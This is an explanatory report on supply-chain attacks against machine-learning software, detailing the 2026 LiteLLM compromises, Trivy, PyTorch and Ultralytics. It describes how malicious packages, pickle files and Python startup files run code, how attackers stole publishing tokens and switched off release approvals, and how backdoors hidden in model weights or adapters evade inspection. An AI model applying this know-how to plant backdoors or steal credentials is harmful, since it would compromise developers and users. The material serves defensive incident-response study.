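# Rapid detection and response to supply chain compromises in machine-learning software

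## How AI software is put together and how it can be compromised

A supply chain compromise is an attack that reaches its victims by altering software or a model they already trust and download. The attacker changes one shared component, and the victims' computers then fetch it, often automatically and within hours. Developers assemble nearly all modern software from shared components, so the problem is older than AI, but trained models give attackers more components to alter. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), a study of published security advisories, treats pre-trained models, training data, fine-tuning pipelines and prompt templates as parts of the supply chain alongside ordinary packages.

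### From the install command to a running service

Suppose a company wants an assistant that answers customers' questions from its product manuals. A developer starts by running a one-line command to install a library that sends questions to commercial language models. The command downloads the library from a package registry, a public service that distributes software libraries. PyPI is the registry for Python, the language most AI developers use, and npm is the registry for JavaScript.

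The library relies on other packages for tasks such as making web requests or reading configuration files. The installer automatically fetches these dependencies, along with any packages they depend on, so installing one library can bring in dozens of packages. Each package has a maintainer, the person or team with the right to publish new versions, and the developer has probably never heard of most of these maintainers.

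Once the assistant works on the developer's laptop, its code goes to a build pipeline (also called CI/CD), the automated process that tests, assembles and publishes software. The pipeline runs the install command again on a fresh machine, perhaps many times a day. It holds secrets because it has to log in to the cloud service where the assistant will run. A pipeline that publishes a library often also holds a publishing token, a secret that lets its holder upload new versions to a registry.

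The assistant also has to find the right page of the manual. For this, the developer downloads a small open model from a model repository, which hosts trained models the way a registry hosts packages. Hugging Face, the largest, hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). The downloaded file contains the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves.

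The finished service runs in the cloud with keys to the model provider, the customer database and the company's file storage. Every package in it normally has the same access as the developer's own code. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account, a dependency, a pipeline or a model file can therefore get into the service without attacking the company directly.

### Why AI libraries attract attackers

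Attackers who compromise AI software are mainly after credentials. A library that connects an application to several model providers needs access to the credentials for all of them, and can usually reach cloud and database credentials as well. In March 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into one such library, LiteLLM, and the code collected cloud credentials, API keys, database passwords and the keys for logging in to remote machines, according to Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*.

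Frequent updates also help attackers. AI libraries change quickly to keep up with new models, and many users install whichever version is newest. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimated from download counts that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version because the user had not fixed ("pinned") a particular one. The security firm Trend Micro harshly criticizes this habit and recommends a waiting period before any pipeline accepts a new release.

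AI libraries are much the same kind of target as other software. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traced the LiteLLM attack to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner, and linked the same campaign to packages on npm. The attackers seem to have used credentials stolen from one project to compromise the next. PyPI describes this as a cycle in which malware on a developer's machine finds a publishing token, attackers use the token to publish another malicious release, and that release finds more tokens.

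### How a download comes to run code

Installing a Python package can run code as well as copy files. A package may include an installation script, which the installer runs before the developer has used the library. Code can run again when a program imports the package, that is, loads it for use. *Python Import as an Execution Boundary* (Chen and Li, 2026) explains that code run on import can read files, use the network and start other programs before the application calls a single function.

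A package can also install code that runs whenever Python starts. The official documentation for Python's *site* module describes configuration files that do this whether or not the program uses the package they came with. Python 3.15 begins to phase out the older method but introduces a new kind of file with the same effect. An organisation checking whether an attack has reached it therefore has to find out whether any machine installed the package, not just whether its programs used it.

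Attackers use several of these routes. In 370 malicious Python packages, *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025) recorded 155 cases of code that ran at installation and 25 of code that ran on import. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) found the harmful code in the installation script in 38% of 92 packages, in the file that runs on import in 20.7%, and elsewhere in 41.3%. An earlier study had found 68.6% in the installation script, and the newer paper suggests that attackers may be moving to files that security tools watch less closely. However, most malware on PyPI arrives in packages that attackers wrote from scratch, so these proportions may not hold for hijacked genuine libraries.

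Model files can also carry code, depending on their format. The older format, pickle, is Python's general method for saving objects to disk. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and loading the file runs those instructions. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is dangerous because the instructions can fetch functions already on the computer and call them with whatever inputs the file's author chose. Harmless models need this flexibility to rebuild their complicated parts, but an attacker can use it to take over the machine. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page warns users of this risk, and the company lists the functions that each pickle file imports.

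Hugging Face developed the Safetensors format in response. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes a file with a short header that gives the layout of the numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The file contains no instructions, so a program reads the numbers into memory without executing anything from the file. Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face.

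Pickle is still widely used. *PickleBall* (2025) found that 21% of models in repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads were available only as pickle files. Qin and colleagues applied a similar popularity threshold to repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found that 9.3% relied on pickle. The two studies counted somewhat differently, but the gap suggests that new models are moving to safer formats while older pickle models remain in use. Monthly downloads of repositories containing pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025, according to figures in *PickleFuzzer*. These download figures somewhat overstate the danger, since many such repositories keep a pickle file for older programs alongside a safetensors copy, and downloading a repository does not necessarily mean loading the pickle.

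Safer file formats do not remove all the risk. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, found six previously unknown flaws in loading tools that their makers advertised as secure. Each flaw let a crafted model file run code. These tools were designed to store complete models, including their structure, in formats meant to hold only data. Safetensors stores only the weights, so the program must get the model's structure from other code, usually a library and sometimes a script in the same repository. No file format can guarantee that the weights are the ones the original developer produced.

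### Vulnerabilities, malicious releases and altered weights

These routes lead to different kinds of trouble, and the right response to one can be useless or even harmful for another.

A vulnerability is an accidental flaw that an attacker could exploit. GitHub, the code-hosting service, runs a public database of security warnings, and its entries for vulnerabilities list the affected versions and the earliest fixed version. Users should install that version, preferably soon. If nobody exploited the flaw before the update, they need to do nothing more.

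A malicious release is a version of a genuine package or model that an attacker has published or altered to do harm. There is no flaw to repair, so the registry has to withdraw the release and users have to remove it. By then the code may have run and sent their passwords elsewhere, so users also need credential rotation, which means cancelling every password, key and token that the code could have reached and issuing new ones. When attackers hijack an established library, the earlier versions are usually safe, and most users will want to go back to one of them. GitHub's documentation describes malware as having no safe version, which is true of a package written to do harm but usually not of a hijacked library.

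PyPI advises developers to set a "cooldown", for example three days, during which their tools ignore any new release, so that others have time to discover malware in it. The same delay leaves known vulnerabilities unfixed for three more days. PyPI acknowledges this conflict and recommends combining cooldowns with a separate check for urgent fixes. Two widely used update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, already skip the cooldown for security updates. This approach works only if someone has determined whether a given version contains malware or a vulnerability.

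The CVE Program assigns the standard identifiers that security teams worldwide use to track vulnerabilities. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, 2026, prohibit counting general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability but allow counting a product that a supply chain compromise has made malicious. Whether a malicious release of an AI library gets an identifier therefore depends on the judgement of whoever handles it. Any response system that starts from CVE identifiers will miss some of these attacks.

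An attacker can also alter a model's weights to change how it behaves, and the altered file may contain no executable code. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary supply chain attacks, which insert malware. The change might be a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a malicious adapter, a small add-on that adjusts a model for some task, can change behaviour while leaving the original weights untouched.

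Altered weights can't be patched like a faulty line of code, because nobody can look through billions of numbers and pick out the ones that produce the unwanted behaviour. In practice, the organisation has to stop using the model and either go back to a copy from before the alteration or change to another model. Going back requires knowing when the alteration happened. A digital fingerprint shows whether the file matches the one the repository published, but this doesn't help if the published file was already bad. If the file held only numbers, there may be no stolen credentials to replace, but the organisation still has to review what the model produced in the meantime, including the answers it gave, the code it wrote and the applications it approved. An attacker could also combine the two attacks in a pickle file that steals passwords on loading and contains altered weights.

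### The steps of a response

A response to a malicious release roughly follows the order below, but the steps overlap. A careful organisation starts replacing its credentials before it finishes the analysis.

| Step | What has to happen | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Somebody spots odd behaviour in a new version and reports it | Users, security firms, maintainers |
| Confirm | An expert examines the code and establishes that it does harm | Security firms, registry staff, maintainers |
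| Block downloads | The release becomes unavailable | The registry; a maintainer who still controls the account |
| Warn | Alerts name the package, the versions and the times | Maintainers, registries, security firms, agencies |
| Find who is affected | Organisations search their machines and pipelines for the release | Users, with help from security firms and agencies |
| Rotate credentials | Organisations cancel exposed secrets and issue new ones | Users and maintainers, through the services that issued the secrets |
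| Rebuild | Users reinstall from clean versions; the maintainer secures the pipeline and publishes again | Users, maintainers |
| Review | Those involved find the cause and change their rules | All of them |

Blocking downloads ends the exposure window, the time from the upload of a malicious release until the registry stops serving it. PyPI's main tool for this is quarantine, a temporary block on a suspect project while somebody examines it. Before 2024, PyPI's administrators could do little except delete a project, which is nearly irreversible and so was hard to decide on with incomplete evidence. According to PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024), a quarantined project disappears from the index that installers use, its owner cannot modify it, and an administrator can restore it if the alarm was false. PyPI quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024 and restored one of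 them.

PyPI's quarantine applies to a whole project, so when a popular library is compromised, it blocks the safe older versions along with the malicious one. PyPI's developers knew this in 2024. They thought malicious releases in mature projects were rare and put off building a more selective quarantine. That was reasonable then, but such releases are the most important case for AI libraries.

The registry usually acts before any government does because it receives the reports and controls the files. Its administrators need no court order or interagency meeting, and PyPI built the quarantine page so that they could use it from a phone at night or on a holiday. PyPI has since automated part of the work. When attackers compromised the package telnyx a few days after LiteLLM, reports from a pool of trusted researchers triggered the block without an administrator's decision. In its review of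 the year, PyPI (2025) stated that it had handled 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day.

Government agencies have less direct control over packages than the registries do. The Python Software Foundation, a non-profit, runs PyPI, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, has worked with registries as a partner. The programme CISA announced in March 2024 consisted of voluntary security principles, voluntary information sharing and a joint exercise. Although PyPI has the leading role, it had only one full-time security employee at the end of 2024, supported by volunteers.

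Blocking a release also does nothing for machines that have already installed it, so their owners have to be warned. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that GitHub now publishes malware warnings without human review, on the grounds that a queue lasting days would help the attacker. People still check its reviewed advisories on vulnerabilities. To limit the damage from a false or planted malware report, the system halts if an unusually large batch arrives, and staff can withdraw a whole batch at once. The warnings now cover eight package ecosystems, including PyPI. Users have to switch the alerts on, so presumably many will never see one.

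Users must do most of the remaining work. An advisory on the telnyx compromise, in a database run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre CIRCL, tells them to check whether the bad version is present, remove it, replace every secret it might have reached, and then look for anything the attacker left behind to regain access. These secrets include cloud credentials, database passwords and the contents of configuration files. The work might take an afternoon for a single laptop, but it is a much larger job for a company with hundreds of pipelines, which may have no record of which ones installed the package during the few hours when the bad version was available.

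Review can be slow even when the fix is simple. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen publishing token could add a new file to a years-old PyPI release that users had good reason to consider safe. PyPI's developers discussed preventing this in January 2024, but the talks stalled because some projects added files to old releases to support new versions of Python. The LiteLLM and telnyx compromises revived the discussion. A check of 15,000 leading packages found only 56 that had recently added files for this purpose more than 14 days after a release. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports that the registry now blocks such late additions and that it knew of no attacker who had used them.

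## The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026, hour by hour

On March 24, 2026, a group calling itself TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. LiteLLM is a library for connecting to many AI providers. PyPI blocked both versions about two and a half hours after the first upload. Detailed accounts by the maintainers, PyPI and the engineer who reported the malware document the response almost minute by minute. The attack had started nearly a month earlier, in a different project.

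### From Trivy to LiteLLM's publishing token

Trivy, a free scanner maintained by Aqua Security, checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically in their build pipelines. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's own pipeline in late February and took a token with broad permissions over the project. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but it missed some, so the attackers kept their access.

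They used it on March 19. At about 17:43 UTC they altered two add-ons that run Trivy inside GitHub's pipeline service, and soon afterwards they published a malicious version of the scanner itself, 0.69.4. Pipelines often request an add-on by its version tag, a label that anyone controlling the project can move from one copy of the code to another. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags on the main add-on to copies containing their own script. They also copied the author names, dates and descriptions of the original changes to make the history look normal. The script stole the pipeline's secrets before running the real scan, so users saw the output they expected.

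Aqua Security's staff identified the attack at about 20:38, but removing the malicious copies took longer. Docker's *CVE-2026-33634*, a vulnerability database entry, gives an exposure window of about three hours for the malicious scanner and about twelve for the main add-on. On March 22 the attackers got back into Aqua Security's systems and published two more malicious versions of Trivy, which stayed available for about ten hours.

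Meanwhile, the group was using what it had stolen. Datadog Security Labs traced a worm (malware that spreads by itself) that took npm publishing tokens from infected machines. Between March 20 and 22, the worm used them to publish infected versions of more than 40 packages. The same infrastructure served a script that erased machines whose time zone and language settings looked Iranian. On March 23 the attackers altered pipeline add-ons and editor extensions belonging to Checkmarx, another security company. The malware in Trivy carried TeamPCP's name. Aqua Security acknowledged that the name could have been planted to mislead investigators but found the attribution plausible because the code resembled the group's earlier tools.

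LiteLLM's pipeline also ran Trivy, which it installed without pinning a version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Krrish Dholakia and Ishaan Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, wrote that every step of the pipeline shared one environment, where the PyPI publishing token was stored as a long-lived secret. Trivy could therefore read the token, although a scanner has no need for it.

The evidence for this route is good but incomplete. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* examined logs from the pipeline job that installed Trivy. Every run it sampled from March 19 to 24 had installed version 0.69.3, which was clean, so the firm treated the Trivy connection as a working hypothesis. On March 25, in a reply to dot_treo's *Tell HN*, a post on the technology forum Hacker News, Dholakia said that a bad version of Trivy had run in the pipeline. Both accounts can be true, because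 Boost Security saw only some of the runs. None of these accounts identifies the run that leaked the token.

By March 24 the Trivy attack had been public for four days. The Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026), a notice dated March 20, reported that a few of the foundation's projects used the Trivy add-on and that its staff had already agreed on what to disable. LiteLLM's publishing token still worked on March 24. One Hacker News user asked Dholakia why the company had not replaced its credentials, and another replied that anyone who took an evening off could have missed the news. That is a fair defense of a small team, but cancelling the token in those four days would probably have prevented the uploads.

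### Two releases in thirteen minutes

The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 straight to PyPI at 10:39 and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. Neither version had a matching release on the project's GitHub page.

In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the file for LiteLLM's proxy, a server that an organisation can run to handle all its requests to AI providers. It ran only when a program loaded the proxy. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* concluded that a developer who had installed 1.82.7 but used only the rest of the library was safe. Version 1.82.8 kept this code and added a Python startup file, so any Python program on the machine would launch the malware. Trend Micro saw the thirteen-minute gap between the two versions as a sign of how quickly the attackers could change their method. The new method reached many more machines, but it also led to the attack's discovery.

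Besides passwords, keys and cloud credentials, both versions collected configuration files, command history and cryptocurrency wallets. The formal advisory, reproduced in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026), adds that the code also tried to request secrets directly from cloud services, so a victim could lose credentials that had never been stored on the infected machine. The malware encrypted the collected data and sent it to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own.

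The malware then installed a program disguised as a "System Telemetry Service", which contacted the attackers for instructions. If the machine belonged to a cluster managed with Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many computers, the malware tried to install the program on every computer in the cluster. Uninstalling LiteLLM did not remove the program from any of these machines.

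### When the releases were available

Published accounts differ on when the exposure began and ended. The security company Wiz (2026) put the uploads at about 08:30 and the quarantine at 11:25. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives an upload time of 10:39 and says the packages were live for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's download analysis also uses 11:25 for the quarantine but gives an exposure of 46 minutes. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* puts the quarantine at about 13:38, roughly three hours after the first upload.

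The start time is easier to establish than the end time. The maintainers, Snyk and Trend Micro all give 10:39. PyPI published intervals instead of clock times, and said the first report of malware came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Counting from 10:39 gives 11:58, the minute FutureSearch, the company whose engineer investigated the malware, recorded emailing PyPI's security team. No similar match supports a start time of 08:30.

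The quarantine cannot have happened at 11:25, because FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack*, a timed record of the investigation, shows that the engineer downloaded a fresh copy of version 1.82.8 from PyPI at 11:58. PyPI gives the whole window as 2 hours and 32 minutes, which puts the quarantine at about 13:11 if counted from the first upload. Counting from the second upload would put it at about 13:24, but then the time of the first report would no longer match FutureSearch's email.

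| Time on March 24 (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers upload version 1.82.7 | LiteLLM |
| 10:52 | Attackers upload version 1.82.8 | FutureSearch |
| 10:58 | A FutureSearch engineer's computer installs 1.82.8 automatically | FutureSearch |
| 11:09 | The engineer forces the frozen computer to restart | FutureSearch |
| 11:40 | The engineer identifies the malware | FutureSearch |
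| 11:48 | A user named isfinne posts a public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page | Boost Security |
| 11:58 | FutureSearch reports the malware to PyPI | FutureSearch |
| 12:02 | FutureSearch publishes a warning on its website | FutureSearch |
| 12:49 | Attackers close the warning on GitHub | Boost Security |
| 12:58–13:01 | Attackers make 70 of the company's private repositories public | Boost Security |
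| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM | Calculated from PyPI's intervals |
| By 16:00 | LiteLLM's team and PyPI delete the two releases | Dholakia and Jaff |
| 16:15 | The formal advisory appears | Schaumann |
| By 20:15 | PyPI lifts the quarantine | FutureSearch |

These discrepancies matter to anyone checking whether they installed the malware. An organisation that relied on the 40-minute figure would have missed nearly two hours of possible infections. In its notice, LiteLLM told users to check everything from 10:39 to 16:00, which is longer than necessary but safe. It also offered volunteers' scripts for searching pipeline records, but by default these covered only jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44. By PyPI's figures, they would have missed the last 27 minutes in which the malware was available.

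### How a crash exposed the malware

The engineer, Callum McMahon, had not typed any command to install LiteLLM. McMahon's code editor, Cursor, launched a small helper program that FutureSearch had mostly stopped using. The helper depended on LiteLLM and did not specify a version, so the launcher fetched the newest one, which the attackers had uploaded six minutes earlier.

The malware's startup file launched a second copy of Python to do the stealing. But every copy of Python reads the startup file, so the second copy launched a third, and so on without end. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) calls this a bug in the malware. Within minutes the laptop was running about 11,000 processes and had practically stopped responding. McMahon photographed the list of processes and forced a restart. The malware had begun to install its lasting component two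 minutes earlier, but it left behind only an empty file.

McMahon, who had no training in security research, then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to find out what had happened. It first answered that the processes were harmless and had probably come from Claude Code itself, which runs commands in a similar encoded form. McMahon did not believe this and kept asking. After 27 minutes the assistant found the startup file among the downloaded packages and listed the credentials the file had probably exposed. FutureSearch argues that AI tools now let ordinary developers raise the alarm much faster. The tool clearly helped here, although a less stubborn user might have accepted its first answer.

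Other people found the malware at about the same time. On Hacker News, dot_treo described a laptop that ran out of memory in the same way, and found the malicious code in the proxy file. A GitHub warning by isfinne appeared ten minutes before FutureSearch's email to PyPI, though Boost Security does not explain how isfinne found the malware. At least two of the three discoveries began with the same mistake by the attackers.

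A version without the mistake might have lasted much longer, a view that FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* attributes to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. How much longer is hard to say, but two other attacks in the same campaign offer some guidance. The malicious Trivy add-ons ran without visible trouble, and Aqua Security identified them in about three hours. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, TeamPCP published malicious versions of telnyx, a library for telephone services, and Datadog's analysis mentions no comparable fault in the code. PyPI received the first report after 1 hour and 45 minutes and blocked the package after 3 hours and 42 minutes. People had reason to be alert in both cases, since Trivy's team had already dealt with one intrusion and researchers were watching for TeamPCP's next target.

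On the morning of March 24, the researcher Adnan Khan saw messages from the attackers on the chat service Telegram. They promised another large supply chain attack and hinted at how popular the target was on GitHub. Another researcher, Rami McCarthy, worked out that the target was LiteLLM. Boost Security does not give a time zone for the messages, so it is unclear whether they came before the uploads.

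With so many people watching this group, malware without bugs would probably have survived for several hours, or perhaps a day. The missing GitHub release was a clear sign that something was wrong, but no account mentions anyone noticing it before the crashes. If the attackers had stopped at version 1.82.7, kept silent and left GitHub alone, the malware might have lasted for days or longer.

### The attackers interfere with the response

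By the time the warnings appeared, the attackers also controlled Dholakia's GitHub account. At 12:49 they used it to close isfinne's warning, which had been open for 61 minutes. They then buried the warning under spam comments. Boost Security found that 293 of the 334 comments on the page were generic messages, such as thanks for a helpful tip, built from eight phrases. They came from 123 accounts, about three-quarters of which were more than two years old. Many seemed to belong to real developers, and Boost Security thinks the attackers had stolen their login sessions. Many of the same accounts had flooded a discussion of the Trivy attack a few days earlier.

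A few minutes later the attackers made 70 of the company's private repositories public, apparently with a script, since it took just over three minutes. Some contained the settings that business customers used for their own LiteLLM services. Two repositories that apparently held credentials or keys were still public when Boost Security published its report. This leak was separate from the one on PyPI, so blocking the package could not stop it.

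The attackers also got into GitHub, which a stolen PyPI token does not explain. Boost Security infers that they had Dholakia's personal GitHub token as well, because they defaced 182 of Dholakia's personal repositories in addition to the company's. LiteLLM's pipeline held GitHub tokens, so Trivy could have exposed these too, but whether it did is unclear from the published accounts.

The takeover left users unsure whom to believe. A new GitHub account appeared under a name similar to Dholakia's, with a photograph of someone holding a handwritten, dated sign. Boost Security could not tell whether it belonged to Dholakia, locked out of the old account, or to an attacker mocking the investigation. That afternoon the attackers partly controlled the project's own page, where users would normally look for instructions, so users needed the warnings that FutureSearch and others had posted elsewhere.

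### Quick blocking, slow recovery

PyPI quarantined the LiteLLM package 72 minutes after the first report. The block took effect for everyone at once, and users did not have to do anything. PyPI and LiteLLM handled the compromise, and their accounts mention no government involvement.

The quarantine also made safe versions of LiteLLM unavailable for up to seven hours. One Hacker News user complained that this was breaking systems that relied on older versions known to be good. Others replied that nobody could yet be sure which versions were good. LiteLLM didn't publish its list of verified versions until March 27, after comparing 20 earlier PyPI releases with the source code and finding them all clean. Blocking the whole project was reasonable for the first few hours, when the attackers might have altered more than two releases.

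Finding the victims was much harder. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, but the count does not show who installed them or whether the code ran. Some users, like McMahon, had LiteLLM only as a dependency and may not have known it was there. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed at least one malicious version.

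LiteLLM published the first search scripts on March 25, a day after the attack. They could search pipeline records on the hosting services GitHub and GitLab, but not developers' laptops. Datadog advised organisations to distinguish machines that merely had the package from those that had probably run it, and to treat a machine as compromised unless they could prove the code had not run. Cleanup could fail even on a machine known to be infected. McMahon deleted the infected files, then set off the malware again by reopening the editor.

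LiteLLM then rotated its credentials. It deleted its PyPI publishing tokens on the day of the attack, and within three days it had deleted or replaced every other key that the attackers might have reached. Boost Security estimated that the pipeline job that ran Trivy had access to more than 230 secrets. That figure is an upper limit on what the attackers could have taken from the job, and it overstates the number of secrets because the firm's list also includes ordinary settings such as region names and version numbers.

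There is no reliable figure for how many credentials the malware stole from LiteLLM's users, or for how many of those the owners have since replaced. Neither PyPI nor LiteLLM has estimated either number. The security firm CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026), from August, refers to evidence from more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 potentially exposed pipelines. These figures cover the whole TeamPCP campaign, and the attackers did not necessarily steal anything from a "potentially exposed" pipeline. Still, the figures suggest that replacing the credentials would have taken far longer than a few days.

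The order of that work matters because some stolen credentials allow further attacks. The Trivy team's rotation on March 1 missed a few credentials, which let the attackers back in, and from there they reached LiteLLM and its users. Datadog recommended starting with credentials that allow someone to publish code, enter build pipelines, read shared stores of secrets or create new infrastructure. It also told organisations to review anything they had recently published from an exposed pipeline.

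LiteLLM brought in Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, and paused all new releases. It published a clean version, 1.83.0, on March 30, six days after the attack. By then it had moved testing, scanning and publishing into separate environments, so that a compromised scanner could no longer read the publishing credentials. It was also adopting PyPI's Trusted Publishing system, which accepts uploads from an approved pipeline using short-lived tokens. FutureSearch argued that Trusted Publishing would have prevented the March attack, because a stolen PyPI token alone would not have been enough. The system offers less protection when attackers control the pipeline. LiteLLM acknowledged in later incident reports that its own pipeline built, signed and published another malicious release in October 2026.

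## Other compromised AI libraries, 2022 to 2026

Attackers used AI libraries to reach developers before the LiteLLM takeover in March 2026, and they have done so several times since. The earliest well-known case dates from December 2022. Attackers later got into LiteLLM a second time, and the most recent case, in November 2026, involved a Microsoft library.

### Two early cases: PyTorch and Ultralytics

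PyTorch is one of the main libraries for building and training AI models. Its developers publish experimental "nightly" builds on their own download server. In December 2022, these builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which was hosted on the same server. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, so an attacker uploaded a malicious package there under the same name. Python's installer checked both sources and installed the one from PyPI.

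The attacker used a technique called dependency confusion, which didn't require stealing a password or breaking into PyTorch. A list of supply chain attacks kept by the security firm ReversingLabs includes an earlier case in which the researcher Alex Birsan used the same technique to get into more than 35 large companies, including Microsoft and Apple.

PyTorch warned everyone who had installed a nightly build on Linux between December 25 and 30. The malware collected login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. Someone claiming to be responsible later described it as security research and said they had deleted the data, but the victims could not verify this. PyTorch renamed the dependency and took over the old name on PyPI. Its stable releases were not affected.

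In December 2024, an attacker compromised Ultralytics, a library for recognising objects in images. The attacker proposed a change to the project on GitHub from a branch whose name was itself a command. The build pipeline ran the command, which let the attacker plant code in files that a later publishing job reused. The project's own pipeline then published version 8.3.41 with a hidden program that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines.

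A user noticed that the Ultralytics package on PyPI didn't match the code on GitHub. The maintainers withdrew the release after about 12 hours and replaced it with 8.3.42, but they hadn't yet found the cause, and the replacement contained the same miner. It stayed up for about an hour. Two days later, the attacker uploaded two more malicious versions directly, using an old publishing token that was probably stolen in the first attack. Ultralytics no longer needed the token because it had moved to Trusted Publishing, but the token still worked.

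### The May 2026 wave

The Ultralytics attacker wanted computing time, but the attackers of 2026 have mostly wanted credentials. On May 11, the security firm Aikido found malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, according to a notice from LiteLLM. The campaign, a worm known as Mini Shai-Hulud, collected credentials through both registries at once. It reached TanStack's web development tools and two AI projects: Guardrails AI, a library that checks what models produce, and the French company Mistral AI's Python library for calling its models.

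The malicious Mistral release, 2.4.6, ran its code when a program imported the library, so a machine that had downloaded the package but never imported it was safe, unlike a machine with the second malicious LiteLLM version from March. LiteLLM advised anyone who had imported the release to treat every secret on the machine as stolen, including cloud credentials and GitHub tokens. LiteLLM's users were not affected because LiteLLM contacts Mistral's service directly and doesn't use the library.

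The list includes so many npm packages that the attack doesn't appear to have targeted AI in particular. A worm spreads to whatever packages its stolen tokens allow it to publish, and AI libraries are now common enough that a large attack will affect some of them.

### LiteLLM again, in October

On May 27, sixteen days after Aikido's discovery, LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI agents that write code and propose changes on GitHub. In the company's own account of its investigation, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Jensen and Wang (2026) report that staff soon noticed the error, removed the file and flagged the exposed keys for cancellation, but that nobody cancelled the master key.

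An attacker used it to enter the Agent Platform on October 10. The platform stored a GitHub token so that its agents could submit code. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions, although a separate account with few permissions would have been enough. GitHub doesn't require a second login step for changes made with this kind of token, even sensitive ones.

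At about 22:11 UTC that evening, the attacker started pipeline jobs that sent out two engineers' tokens, then deleted the records of those jobs within minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). Jensen and Wang found that the attacker also searched several other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI providers' models. The attacker held this access for eleven days before publishing anything.

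On October 21 the attacker set out to make LiteLLM's release pipeline fetch its code from a lookalike repository whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen. The change needed an approval that the attacker couldn't get, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protection. Releases normally also needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule earlier that week to get fixes out faster, so any two engineers could together start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to lift the rule anyway, though more conspicuously.

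LiteLLM's pipeline built and signed version 1.107.0 like any other release. It reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC, and seven minutes later the pipeline published it as container images, ready-to-run copies that many companies install through Docker. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security firm Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06. That was 27 minutes after the upload, compared with 79 minutes in March.

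The rest of the response was no faster than in March. It was early morning in California, and LiteLLM's staff learned of the release shortly before 13:00. PyPI quarantined it at 13:23, 77 minutes after Machluf's report, compared with 72 minutes in March. The container images stayed up until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people who could remove them. Docker users often request a label such as "latest" instead of a version number, and PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, lists "main-stable" among the labels that led to the malware. Some users who were trying to avoid the newest version may therefore have received it anyway.

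The malicious release again ran whenever Python started. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found two separate startup files, one that stole credentials and one that let the attacker back in. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that the targets included passwords saved in browsers and the AI providers' keys that a LiteLLM server keeps in its database. Users had to delete the malicious files and then replace every secret the machine could reach, because reinstalling a clean version over the bad one was not enough.

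Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the compromised LiteLLM package. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials could reach. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026), one of the first public analyses, appeared at 13:41. A company that read it immediately had at most about two and a half hours to cancel its Amazon credentials before the testing began. Many companies would need longer than that to find out whether they had installed the package.

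LiteLLM removed all members from its GitHub organisation except one trusted account, and began cancelling all tokens for internal systems and outside services. On October 23 it replaced the key that signs its container images, and in November it moved to a signing method that needs no stored key. The security firm Trail of Bits has since reviewed the code, and LiteLLM is releasing the resulting fixes over several weeks. The company also opened a private registry where customers can get fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities before attackers can study them. Early access to fixes is a reasonable response to accidental flaws, but it does little to protect against a stolen token.

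### Did October follow from March?

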